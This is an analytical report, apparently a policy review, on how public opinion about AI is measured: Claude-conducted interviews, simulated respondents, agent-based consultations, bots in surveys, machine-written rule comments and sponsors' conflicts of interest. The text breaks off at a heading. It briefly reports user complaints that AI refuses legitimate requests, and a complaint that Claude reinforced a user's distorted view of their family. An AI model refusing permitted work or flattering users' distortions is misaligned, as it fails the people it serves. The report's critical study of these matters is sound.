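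Anthropic also redacted the names of other companies' AI products. Participants could talk about any AI they used, but the published quotations name only Claude. One of the first quotations credits Claude with a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones, while praise for ChatGPT would appear as praise for an unnamed AI. The same applies to blame, and Anthropic did publish a complaint that Claude had encouraged a user's distorted view of their family. Readers therefore can't use the quotations to compare companies. If Anthropic redacted the names before the interviews were coded, the only product name left was the one Claude might be expected to favour, given the experiments on models and their makers.

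### Complaints that AI is too restricted

The 13 main categories of concern include "overrestriction", the complaint that AI companies block legitimate requests or are too paternalistic. At 11.7%, it was almost twice as common as existential risk. According to the passages of the appendix that benn quotes, Anthropic derived its categories by grouping similar answers. Participants didn't choose from a list, so the complaint presumably came from users.

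The concern that AI refuses too many requests belongs in a separate count from the concern about malicious use. A person with the first concern probably wants fewer safeguards, while someone with the second probably wants more. A single total for "concerned about AI" would combine the two.

The setting may explain why unreliability came first in the interviews, ahead of jobs. Anthropic invited participants inside the product and told them that it would also use their answers to improve its models and services. People who expect a product's maker to read their answers have a reason to report faults.

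### Claude's coding of the answers

The appendix describes the classifiers as "hand-validated", according to benn, but the main report gives no error rates. The effect of the definitions is easier to see, since unreliability is a concern for 26.7% of people in one chart and 37% in another. The first figure counts people who raised it in answer to the concerns question, and the second counts anyone who discussed it substantively anywhere in the interview. Both are legitimate, but a newspaper could report either as the share of users who find AI unreliable.

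Anthropic had published more detail about an earlier study of how people use Claude for emotional support. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations and Claude agreed with them on 84% to 94%, depending on the question. It also includes the prompts and reports that a Claude-based sentiment classifier was right on only 67.6% of tweets in a standard three-way test, where the best system known scored 73.4%. Anthropic attributes most of the disagreements to its classifier measuring the tone of the language rather than the opinion about the subject. These scores come from an older model and different tasks, so they don't apply to the interviews.

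The Pew Research Center used a model to sort 24,000 descriptions of podcast episodes. It compared the model's output with researchers' coding of more than 2,000 descriptions, and required the model to do about as well as Pew's trained staff.

Error rates matter most for rare categories. If the classifier for existential risk had a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, the reported 6.7% would correspond to a true share of about 2%. With a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.99, the true share would be about 8%.

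In the survey, AI "going rogue" ranked below harms such as criminal use and surveillance, but every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of Americans. This casts doubt on the claim in Hybrid Horizons that the 6.7% is a sign that ordinary users have little interest in the dangers that preoccupy AI experts. Few people may think of AI going rogue unprompted, while many more take it seriously when someone mentions it.

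Anthropic also found that concern about jobs and the economy was the strongest predictor of a person's overall attitude to AI. However, Claude-based classifiers produced both measures from the same transcripts. If the classifiers wrongly scored a gloomy passage about redundancy as dislike of AI, the link would look stronger than it is.

OpenAI has similarly used ChatGPT to classify ChatGPT conversations, according to benn. That study examined how people use the product, not what they think of AI.

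### Talking to an AI about AI

People may answer questions about AI differently when the interviewer is an AI. Some may be too polite to tell it that AI is useless, and others may enjoy saying so. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its first 1,250 interviews under the heading "demand characteristics", which are cues about a study's purpose that lead participants to change their behaviour.

Anthropic's data suggest that people may describe their use of AI in flattering terms. In those first interviews, 65% of participants said that AI mainly helped them with tasks rather than doing the tasks for them. Claude's usage records show this kind of help in only 47% of tasks. Anthropic offers several explanations, including differences between the people interviewed and the people in the usage records. If participants were protecting their image, they might have done the same with a human interviewer.

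Anthropic thought people were unusually candid in the later interviews. Participants wrote about grief, mental illness and money troubles, and Anthropic suggests in the appendix that there is "little social cost to vulnerability" when the listener isn't a person, as benn reports. A commenter on the Hybrid Horizons article disagrees, having run large surveys inside other products and received intensely personal answers to simple open questions, with no AI involved. Without a comparison group, Anthropic can't tell whether the AI interviewer made people more candid.

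Experiments with AI interviewers show that the method works, but they leave this question largely open. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), people rated the AI interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality, and their answers contained arguments that a long standard questionnaire had not captured. Their style also differed between spoken and typed answers. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), 86% of those who completed a survey by phone had a neutral or positive experience of the AI interviewer, but this figure excludes anyone who hung up. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, lists the effect of hostility towards AI as an open question.

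AI interviewers can also change how much people say. In *Can AI interview?*, the AI asked an average of 31 questions, while human interviewers asked 14. The AI's interviews produced 65% more text but less per question, about 105 characters compared with about 141. More questions give people more chances to mention a concern, so the number and subjects of follow-ups can affect the percentage of people who mention one.

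Follow-ups also make answers less comparable. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) explains that standard surveys keep the wording the same so that differences between answers reflect the respondents and not the interviewer. Claude's follow-ups differed from person to person. If Claude had asked one enthusiast for more examples of AI's benefits and another about its risks, the first would have given a longer and warmer transcript.

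### What Anthropic published

Most of the criticisms above rely on facts that Anthropic itself disclosed in its reports, including the order of the questions, the redactions and the bias towards satisfied users. In its report on the economics of AI, Anthropic also warns that Claude may have guessed people's occupations and career stages wrongly, and says the results should be confirmed with structured surveys. ISED, by contrast, published no counts of opinions.

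Anthropic also published results that don't flatter AI companies. Near the top of its announcement, it reported the 15% trust figure and the finding that 47% of Americans put legal liability for AI companies among their top three priorities for ensuring that AI benefits humanity. But results that look bad for the industry can still help Anthropic. In the same announcement, the company promotes its own proposals for mandatory safety testing and government power to block dangerous systems, and strong public support for regulation helps to justify them.

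Outsiders can check the first 1,250 interviews, because Anthropic released the transcripts with the participants' consent. But Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that the researcher Tianshi Li used widely available language models to link some of the anonymous interviews with scientists to real people. Releasing 80,508 more transcripts, some of them about illness and bereavement, would expose many more participants.

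The published quotations are no substitute for the transcripts, because Claude chose them as representative. Anthropic says it may share responses from interviews completed after 23 March 2026 with selected outside researchers or journalists, subject to participants' choices, and it has already let three institutions study Claude usage data. Outside researchers could check the job figure by coding a random sample of only 500 transcripts, which would let them estimate the share of participants who raised jobs and the economy to within about four percentage points.

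## Simulated respondents, opinion forecasts and machine-written answers

Both of Anthropic's studies collected answers from real people, whereas with simulated respondents a language model produces the answers. In November 2026, one research team had 3,200 simulated Canadians rate their government's AI strategy, and another had AI agents negotiate AI policy, first for simulated people and then for real ones. Machine-written answers can also end up in data meant to come from people, when bots fill in surveys or chatbots draft comments on proposed rules.

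### Building and checking a simulated respondent

Researchers usually base each simulated respondent on a real person's record from an earlier survey, and can then weight the answers to match the population, as pollsters do. A digital twin is a more detailed simulation of one particular person, based on their past answers or a long interview.

To find out whether the simulation works, researchers need real people's answers to the same question. The obvious check is to compare the averages, but a perfect average can hide a poor simulation. In this invented example, real and simulated people say how strongly they support licences for AI developers, from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for):

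| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% | 3.0 |
| Simulated people | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3.0 |

The simulated answers include no strong views. The standard deviation, which measures the spread of the answers, falls from 1.10 to 0.45. Some researchers use the earth mover's distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one row into the other. Here it is 0.6 steps. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) catalogues the ways researchers validate simulations, and also includes much weaker checks, such as reading the simulated people's explanations to see whether they sound plausible.

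Errors can also cancel out between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support licences, but the simulation gives 75% and 35%. If the groups are equally large, the overall share is still correct at 55%. But the simulated gap between the parties is 40 points instead of 10, so a reader would conclude that the issue divides Americans far more than it does.

### Results against real surveys

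Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 experiment drew attention to simulated respondents because the simulated votes closely tracked real ones, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94, according to *AI-generated survey data*, a summary of early studies. The simulation failed for independents, whose votes are harder to guess from a party label. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from a US election survey, and 48% of the statistical relationships in its answers were wrong. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) says critics mainly worry that researchers will mistake plausible language for valid evidence.

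Also in 2024, Park and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 Americans from interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is a ratio of two accuracy rates, not the share of answers the twins got right. If people repeated their own answers 80% of the time, for example, the twins would match them 68% of the time.

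More recent tests are less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they imitated. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), by Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Their *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the simulations exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

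*Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, by the polling company Verasight, says the company's first simulations came within about 4 percentage points of real results on common political questions. For subgroups, they missed by 10 points on average, and by up to 30 for the smallest. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulations look bad, but Pew's findings are consistent with these results.

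*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested three language models on two surveys of attitudes to automated vehicles, a subject close to AI. The models received about 20%, 50% or 80% of the real answers and predicted the rest. The researchers compared them with two simple methods based on how similar the questions were in meaning. The language models generally did better, so question similarity alone probably doesn't explain their success. But they had real answers from the same survey, which a ministry hoping to avoid a survey would not have.

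### The simulated Canadians

*Conditional Endorsement* turned each of 3,200 records from an international survey of adult skills into a description of a person's education, work, health and use of technology. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered as each person, rating 20 policies from Canada's AI strategy on three six-point scales.

| Question | Ratings in the upper half of the scale |
|---|---|
| Do you support the policy? | 99.5% |
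| Will it benefit you directly? | 56.4% |
| Will it be effective? | 35.9% |

The study's question about effectiveness asked only whether a policy would improve adults' AI literacy, so the results don't show that Canadians like the strategy but doubt that it will work. All the ratings for a reform of consumer privacy law were supportive and 98.5% predicted a personal benefit, but only 10.7% called it effective, which is reasonable because a privacy law doesn't teach anyone about AI. The researchers explain this and say that they do not treat the ratings as estimates of Canadian public opinion.

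The study had no human ratings of the same policies for comparison, but 99.5% support is hard to believe because real populations are rarely so close to unanimous. Even among the 48 simulated people who had never used a digital device, 90.4% of ratings were supportive. Many participants in the government's real consultation were strongly sceptical of generative AI, though they had chosen to take part and answered different questions, so the results aren't directly comparable.

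A general tendency to agree seems a more likely explanation for this result than pro-AI bias. Support was as high for the privacy reform, which would restrict what companies do with data, as for policies that promote AI in health care. The simulated people also agreed readily with each other. The researchers set up 1,533 conversations between a simulated person who had given a policy low ratings on all three scales and one who had given it high ratings. In 91.6% of them, the second speaker began by explicitly agreeing with the first. The instructions to respond to the latest point and add something new probably encouraged this.

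The differences between groups also need cautious interpretation. Among simulated people who used technology heavily at home, 63.4% of ratings predicted a personal benefit, compared with 12.3% among those who had never used a device. The descriptions stated how much technology each person used, so the gap may partly reflect the model's assumptions about people with that level of use, as the researchers acknowledge.

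### Google DeepMind's representative agents

Google DeepMind has tested agents that represent people instead of replacing them. Each agent interviews one person about a policy question, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) hope these agents will let people contribute to more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones that would otherwise require training.

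The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which simulated people worked out rules for "swarms" of AI agents while another model drafted the text. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the simulated people had already agreed. The researchers wanted lasting disagreement, so they switched to a task that required trade-offs. The simulated people had to divide a budget among four priorities, including consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

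To see who got their way, the researchers measured how much each person's preferred budget overlapped with the group's final one:

overlap = 100 − (sum of the differences / 2)

If someone wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the overlap is 80. Across 5,947 discussions, simulated people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on Claude Opus 5, while those built on Mistral Large had the least. If a government let people bring their own agents to a consultation, some people would have more say because of the model they used or the instructions they knew to give.

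The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who tried three ways of setting a budget for AI safety and rated each out of 10:

| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The person discusses the budget with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent represents the person in the discussion | 6.9 |
| One model interviews the person and sets the budget alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that, on a separate questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part directly. On the ratings in the table, the agents closed just over half of the gap. People found the agents nearly as fair as direct discussion, though one participant felt their agent had been "steamrolled".

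None of the three methods involved talking to other people. When asked to compare having an agent with joining a discussion among humans, participants were evenly split. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Those who already used AI or viewed it favourably were more satisfied with every method, so people who avoid AI might be less willing to let an agent speak for them.

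### Forecasts of polls and comments

Researchers can check a forecast of public opinion once the poll comes out, but the check is fair only if the poll is newer than the model's training text, which might otherwise contain the result. They can also record their predictions before the human answers arrive. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tests simulated respondents this way.

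*Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, written for Verasight by Morris, Leff and Enns, compared a simulation called THESEUS with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 percentage points of the polls on Donald Trump's approval rating and 1.8 points on which party voters preferred for Congress. It was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and bigger models did not help.

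The small errors are less impressive than they look. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly and it usually changes slowly, so repeating the last poll might do as well. The questions also weren't about AI. Many questions about AI policy are new, so errors on those could be closer to the upper figure. With an error of that size, a forecast that 55% of people will support licences for AI developers could mean actual support of anywhere from 42% to 68%, so a minister couldn't tell from it whether there was a majority.

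Simulations may be better at predicting how much a message changes people's answers than at predicting the answers themselves. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites research in which simulations predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. An experiment might test whether reading an article about layoffs increases support for regulation. If the simulation overstates everyone's support by 10 points, the error cancels out when those who read the article are compared with those who didn't.

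Officials might also want to forecast what people will write about a proposed rule. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal rules and used some of them to test such forecasts. The study gave language models the provisions of proposed rules from 558 dockets (the official files on each rule) and asked what comments the public was likely to submit. Depending on the model, only 18% to 30% of the predicted points matched one that a real commenter had made.

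GPT-5-mini predicted 46 points for a typical docket, close to the actual 48. But it predicted about the same number whether the public had made three points or 12,857, so an agency couldn't have used its predictions to see which proposal would cause an outcry. Telling the models to write as a labour union, a company or an ordinary citizen changed the side they took more than the points they raised. Most models agreed with unions less than with any other group, but so did the human commenters, so this is weak evidence of a bias against unions.

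### Where simulation is still useful

Rothschild and colleagues accept using simulated answers to pretest a questionnaire before fieldwork. For example, "Do you support investing in AI and making it safer?" combines two questions, and a simulated respondent's explanation might reveal the problem before anyone pays for a survey. Simulated answers can also show whether an online form skips to the right question or whether the analysis software runs. The opinions don't need to be realistic for these purposes.

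Using simulated respondents to choose between two wordings is riskier. *Probable but Not Valid* cites evidence that models react to wording changes that don't affect people, and don't reproduce the ways questions normally sway human answers. A simulated pretest could therefore flag harmless wording and miss a leading question.

Simulation can also suggest issues to investigate. In one of the Canadian conversations, the speakers said that payments for attending AI training might reduce someone's social assistance. Officials can check that against the benefit rules, even if few Canadians have thought of it.

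Companies use simulated shoppers in a similar way, to narrow down product ideas before testing them on people. *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which simulated shoppers reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys. That figure measures agreement with survey answers, not how well the simulation predicts what people buy. A health ministry could likewise use simulation to narrow ten leaflets about AI down to three, but it would still need to test those three in a proper trial.

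*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) states that real people answer Pew's surveys and that Pew doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion.

### Bots in online surveys

Pollsters who never use simulation may still receive machine-written answers. Online opt-in surveys pay people who sign themselves up, which makes cheating profitable. In a hypothetical example from the Pew Research Center, someone creates five bot accounts that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, earning $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, people can't open several accounts and take fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat would earn about $22.

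Bots may still be rare in practice. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026) summarises a study by researchers affiliated with Prolific, who examined about 4,800 responses from 12 survey platforms and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. Their detection tool, which Prolific developed, also caught all 125 surveys that they had chatbots fill in. The true detection rate for those chatbots is therefore probably above 97%, but the test can't show how well the tool would catch a bot built to evade it.

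Removing suspicious respondents can make a survey less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three ways of screening out people who make no effort to answer truthfully. One, matching respondents to voter records, increased the error because it removed valid answers.

Pew Research Center reviewers also checked written answers for signs of AI use, including phrases such as "As an AI" and an overly formal style. Two reviewers largely agreed on 300 answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85), but both could mistake a person who writes formally for an AI.

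Even a few machine-written answers can distort a count of themes. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) examined answers about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical human answer had 12 words and one theme, while the typical machine-written answer had 31 words and four themes. If 10 of 100 answers were machine-written and every answer was typical of its kind, those 10 would supply 40 of the 130 mentions of themes, or 31%. The machine-written answers were also more alike, while people concentrated on fewer themes. In a survey about AI, a few machine-written answers could therefore make the public's concerns look more evenly spread than they are.

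### Machine-written comments on proposed rules

Chatbots can also write comments for public consultations, and the DOCKET results allow a rough estimate of the effect. Spangher and colleagues used a language model to classify the agency action requested in each point, in both human comments and GPT-5-mini's predictions. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical docket in which 20% of the points are machine-written.

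| What the point asks for | Human | GPT-5-mini | 80% human, 20% machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the proposal | 43.8% | 85.9% | 52.2% |
| Oppose it | 30.4% | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| Support it | 12.2% | 2.2% | 10.2% |
| Provide information | 10.9% | 5.7% | 9.9% |
| Grant an exemption | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

For opposition, the calculation is 0.80 × 30.4 + 0.20 × 5.1 = 25.3. The mixed docket understates human opposition by about 5 percentage points, and each further 10-point increase in the machine-written share would lower the figure by another 2.5 points.

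But support also falls, so opposition still outweighs it by about five to two. The main distortion is that more of the public seems to want amendments. With an AI bill, this could persuade officials to adjust details that many people would rather they scrapped. It wouldn't necessarily make the public look less worried about AI, because the bill's opponents might include both companies that find it too strict and campaigners who find it too weak.

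The reasons people give would also look different. Appeals to values such as fairness made up 26.6% of the human points but 4.5% of GPT-5-mini's, and appeals to personal experience made up 5.8% and 0.8%, respectively. Procedural arguments, such as complaints that a provision is unclear, made up 15.7% of the human points and 60.3% of GPT-5-mini's. In the mixed docket, procedural arguments would reach 24.6% and overtake appeals to values, at 22.2%, as the most common kind.

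These estimates depend on how people use chatbots. GPT-5-mini was predicting what the public might say, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to help them oppose a rule will presumably get a comment that opposes it. If a campaign wrote the machine-written 20% and every point in it opposed the rule, measured opposition would rise to 44.3% instead of falling to 25.3%. The rules covered many areas of federal policy, so people may argue differently about AI. The comments run to 2026, so chatbots may already have written some that the study counts as human.

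Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments so that a mass campaign doesn't swamp the rest. They acknowledge that this can fail if a chatbot rewrites each copy. An agency could then count one campaign letter as thousands of independent comments.

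## Conflicts of interest among those who measure opinion

Many of those who measure public opinion about AI have a conflict of interest, because they sell AI, promote it, campaign about it or depend on donors who care about it. We can't tell from that alone whether their results are wrong.

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public for advice on a national AI Action Plan, and in April it published 10,068 responses. A think tank, a software company, a professional association, a Harvard team and a newsletter each analysed them, mostly with language models, which allows an unusual comparison of different groups' analyses of the same comments.

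### Who has a stake, and in which direction

AI companies usually benefit from low public concern, because worried people may buy less and demand more rules. But the companies don't all want the same rules. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked the government to override state AI laws, while Anthropic favoured compulsory tests of powerful models for national security risks. Evidence that the public wants compulsory testing would help Anthropic's case more than OpenAI's.

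Companies that sell analysis tools have a different stake, since they gain if their tools look fast and reliable, whether or not the results are favorable to AI. In a Microsoft presentation that offers discounts to US agencies, Babayan and Jordan (2026) list public comment analysis among the federal uses of generative AI. Microsoft has both kinds of stake, because it also sells AI products and sent OSTP its own advice on the plan.

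Ministries often have instructions to promote AI. According to the page where NITRD, a federal research coordination office, hosts the comments, the plan should "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Officials with that task look more successful if the public seems to share that goal. A safety regulator might win a bigger budget if the public seems alarmed.

Advocacy groups can benefit from more public concern about AI or from less. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, the newsletter Transformer holds that AI might pose risks to society as a whole, and its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* questioned the influence of donors to the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer. The centre replied that donors have no control over what its journalists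 write. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster technological progress, accepts no corporate donations, but it campaigns for policies such as quicker permits for data centres.

Academics can have commercial ties too. Carvão is a former IBM executive who advises technology start-ups and invests venture capital, as his paper discloses.

### How a stake can change a result

Suppose 60% of adults are worried about AI, and a chatbot company would prefer a lower figure. It surveys its own customers, of whom 52% are worried. It asks about "the AI tools you use" instead of AI in general, and the share falls to 45%. It then counts mild worry as "mixed", which lowers the share to 38%. The company could defend each of these choices, and nobody has invented or mislabelled an answer.

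A campaign group could push the figure up in the same way, by surveying its mailing list and counting every mention of a risk as worry. Either could also decide not to publish its results, or try several models and prompts, which Baumann and colleagues found was usually enough to produce a false difference between groups.

The choice of model can affect results even when nobody makes it for gain. Carvão and colleagues compared Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on the Action Plan comments, and the two models agreed on about 85% of the labels for people's broad outlook on AI. The team used Gemini for the full analysis because it was much cheaper. If the models disagreed at the same rate across all the comments, the choice affected the labels of more than 1,400 of them.

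### The same comments, analysed by five organisations

The analyses largely agree on what the public said. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) reports that individuals sent 93% of the submissions, and that about 95% of those were about AI and copyright. It describes over 90% of the individual submissions as negative, very short and "non-substantive", so at least 83% of all submissions were negative. Meyers's *Listening at Scale* (2025), written for Microsoft, puts that share at 86%. Transformer's *I summarised the AI Action Plan comments for you* also found public sentiment overwhelmingly negative.

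These organisations have quite different interests, so their agreement is good evidence that none of them greatly misreported the overall mood. The comments were probably easy to classify, since thousands of people called AI companies' practices "theft". The organisations differed much more in what they did next.

Transformer generated a summary of every comment and opened with the public's hostility. It said copyright was by far the most common topic, followed by job losses, the environment and safety risks, and concluded that most people wanted regulation.

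IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations, which it thought were the most likely to contain substantive policy ideas. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. But IFP described in detail only popular topics that overlapped with its own "interest areas", and infrastructure was the only one of the top three that did. Export controls, with 194 recommendations, and open-source AI, with 156, each got a section.

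The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared 755 submissions from organisations with the plan that the White House released in July. It found that the plan reflected calls for AI education, energy infrastructure and cooperation with industry. The plan omitted three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and safeguards for high-risk uses. The IAPP also noted that nearly all the individuals who made submissions had raised copyright.

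Carvão and colleagues read 45 responses closely, 34 of them from companies, investors or business associations and none from private individuals. They used Gemini to sort the rest by type of sender and by six "worldviews", such as "Accelerationist" and "Safety Advocate". They emphasised the divide between industry, which wanted American leadership and light regulation, and civil society, which wanted accountability. Their "Civil Society" group combined private individuals with universities, governments and the bank JPMorgan.

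The six worldviews did not include opposition to AI itself, although it was one of the plainest messages in the comments. Gemini assigned no valid second worldview to 463 civil society comments, and the researchers found that these were deeply sceptical of AI, with some calling for a halt to its development. The researchers noticed the omission and reported it.

Microsoft's series continued with *From Individual Voices to Collective Insight* (Meyers, 2025), which used a tool that maps connections between ideas. When asked for the key trends among individuals, the tool produced a list that began with privacy and mentioned creative rights only at the end. The last paper in the series, *Creating an AI Policy Analysis Copilot* (Meyers, 2025), showed how to put the tool inside Microsoft's Copilot and Teams products.

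| Organisation | Comments it focused on | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | All 10,068 | Public hostility to AI, and copyright |
| IFP | 721 from organisations | Policy ideas in its areas of interest |
| IAPP | 755 from organisations | Requests that the plan met or ignored |
| Carvão and colleagues | 45 in depth, the rest by model | The divide between industry and civil society |
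| Microsoft | All 10,068 | What its software could extract, and how fast |

### Interest, method or purpose

IFP wanted detailed policy ideas, which is enough to explain why it set aside comments from individuals. The choice still looks suspicious, because it removes most of the hostility to AI. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) made a similar choice for a different purpose in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets about AI and removed 10,452 for being under two pages long, about 80% of them written by individuals. They were studying the evidence that commenters cite, and expected little of it in short comments.

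The meaning of "substantive" is a better reason for concern. IFP's description covers more than 8,300 comments from individuals. Carvão and colleagues had Gemini discard comments without meaningful policy input, and it removed only 485. One of those asked for data centres in Utah and another called AI a "huckster scam", so the filter removed comments on both sides. An illustrator who writes "make them ask before they train on my work" has made a policy request in nine words. Whether that counts as substantive depends on who defines the term, and IFP doesn't define it.

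Microsoft's list probably began with privacy because of the tool's method. The tool groups ideas by how they connect, not by how often people mention them, so a complaint from thousands of people needn't take up more space than one from a few dozen. It also split the question into five narrower ones and used privacy as an example of a topic in one of them. The answer drew on just over 800 of the 10,068 documents. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and might prefer officials to hear less about copyright, but Meyers used a copyright complaint as his worked example in the same article. He also warned that the results depend on the question.

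Microsoft's stake as a vendor could have mattered more in the choice of models. Meyers compared six models, all from OpenAI, and had one of them, o1, judge the results. He spot-checked the output but did not report how accurately the models matched human labels. He called this a quick evaluation and recommended more reliable tools, also from Microsoft, for official use.

IFP's selection of topics follows its interests most closely. In its submission to OSTP, IFP (2025) had asked for action on data centres, open-source AI, research, model testing, skilled workers and export controls. All six match topics it later described in detail. IFP stated how it chose the topics, so the selection is not deceptive. The title is more misleading, because it is a question about what "America" thinks, while the detailed sections cover only what organisations recommended. Carvão and colleagues make a similar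 mistake in calling the comments "a representative snapshot of America's opinions on AI", since the commenters selected themselves.

The organizations' interests predict some of the other results poorly. Transformer, a newsletter concerned with large-scale AI risks, put copyright first and mentioned existential risk in brackets. Transformer and IFP share a major funder but gave the public's hostility very different prominence. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for Progress General Support 2023* (2023) records grants to IFP of $9.3 million over three years. The IAPP, which had filed comments of its own, named privacy law as a missing topic, as one might expect from privacy professionals, but gave copyright and safeguards as much attention.

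We can't fully separate these explanations, because the five organisations all differed in interest, method and purpose. Some differences in their results would have appeared anyway, since Najera and colleagues got very different themes from the same comments just by changing the model or the prompt.

### Sponsorship in medicine and social media research

Medicine has much better evidence on whether a sponsor's stake changes results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies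 were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, though the evidence for this was low quality.

Standard checks for bias didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies even did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. A company could likewise publish accurate figures on public opinion under a misleading headline.

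Such comparisons can't rule out that companies sponsor trials of drugs that really are better. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a manufacturer's sponsorship made its drug look 49% more effective.

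Most of this effect disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsors had mainly published the trials that went well, and Oostrom found no sign that they had designed trials to favour their drugs. The effect was also smaller after leading journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. If the same is true of opinion research, checking a company's labels would miss the main problem, the surveys it never released.

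Reviews of research on artificial sweeteners and weight offer the closest parallel to competing interpretations of the same comments. According to *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. The sponsored reviews were about 17 times as likely to be favourable, but because there were so few of them, the confidence interval runs from 2 to 127.

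Sponsorship doesn't always have this effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, an analysis of animal research, found larger benefits in the independent studies. Conclusions were still favourable more often in the sponsored studies (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), although that difference could be due to chance. Companies may want accurate animal results because human trials are expensive.

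Research on social media is a closer comparison for AI. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Readers could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20% of cases. Articles with ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This pattern would suit companies that prefer to blame users, but the researchers acknowledge they can't show that industry money caused it.

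These findings are a reason to check opinion research about AI, but we can't use the 1.27 or the 49% to adjust its results. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective, whereas AI companies can gain from different findings. Outsiders can also reread public comments easily, while few could repeat a drug trial. But leading medical journals require trials to be registered, and analysts of public comments usually face no such rule.

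### Objections

Human analysts have interests too. The officials who would otherwise read the comments work for the ministry running the consultation, and often for the minister responsible for it. The ministry therefore has a conflict of interest whether or not it uses a model, but using one can add the supplier's. If 20 agencies use the same model, any tendency to favour its maker could affect all 20 consultations, whereas 20 teams of officials would be less likely to share a single bias.

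Another defence is that companies lose money when they misjudge their customers, so they have good reason to measure opinions accurately. This incentive makes their internal research more credible, as may be the case with the animal studies of statins. It is a weaker reason to trust what they publish, because they can withhold unwelcome findings.

Publishing an unwelcome result is evidence against bias, but its strength depends on how often a biased organisation would publish one. Suppose a company is equally likely to be candid or selective, and that candid companies publish 90% of their unwelcome results and selective ones 45%. Seeing one such result raises the probability that the company is candid from 50% to 67%. A result that seems unwelcome may also serve the company's interests. Microsoft's finding that 86% of comments were negative looks bad for AI, but it also demonstrates a product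 that Microsoft sells. Similarly, Anthropic's finding that few Americans trust AI companies supports its case for regulation.

### Evidence of distortion

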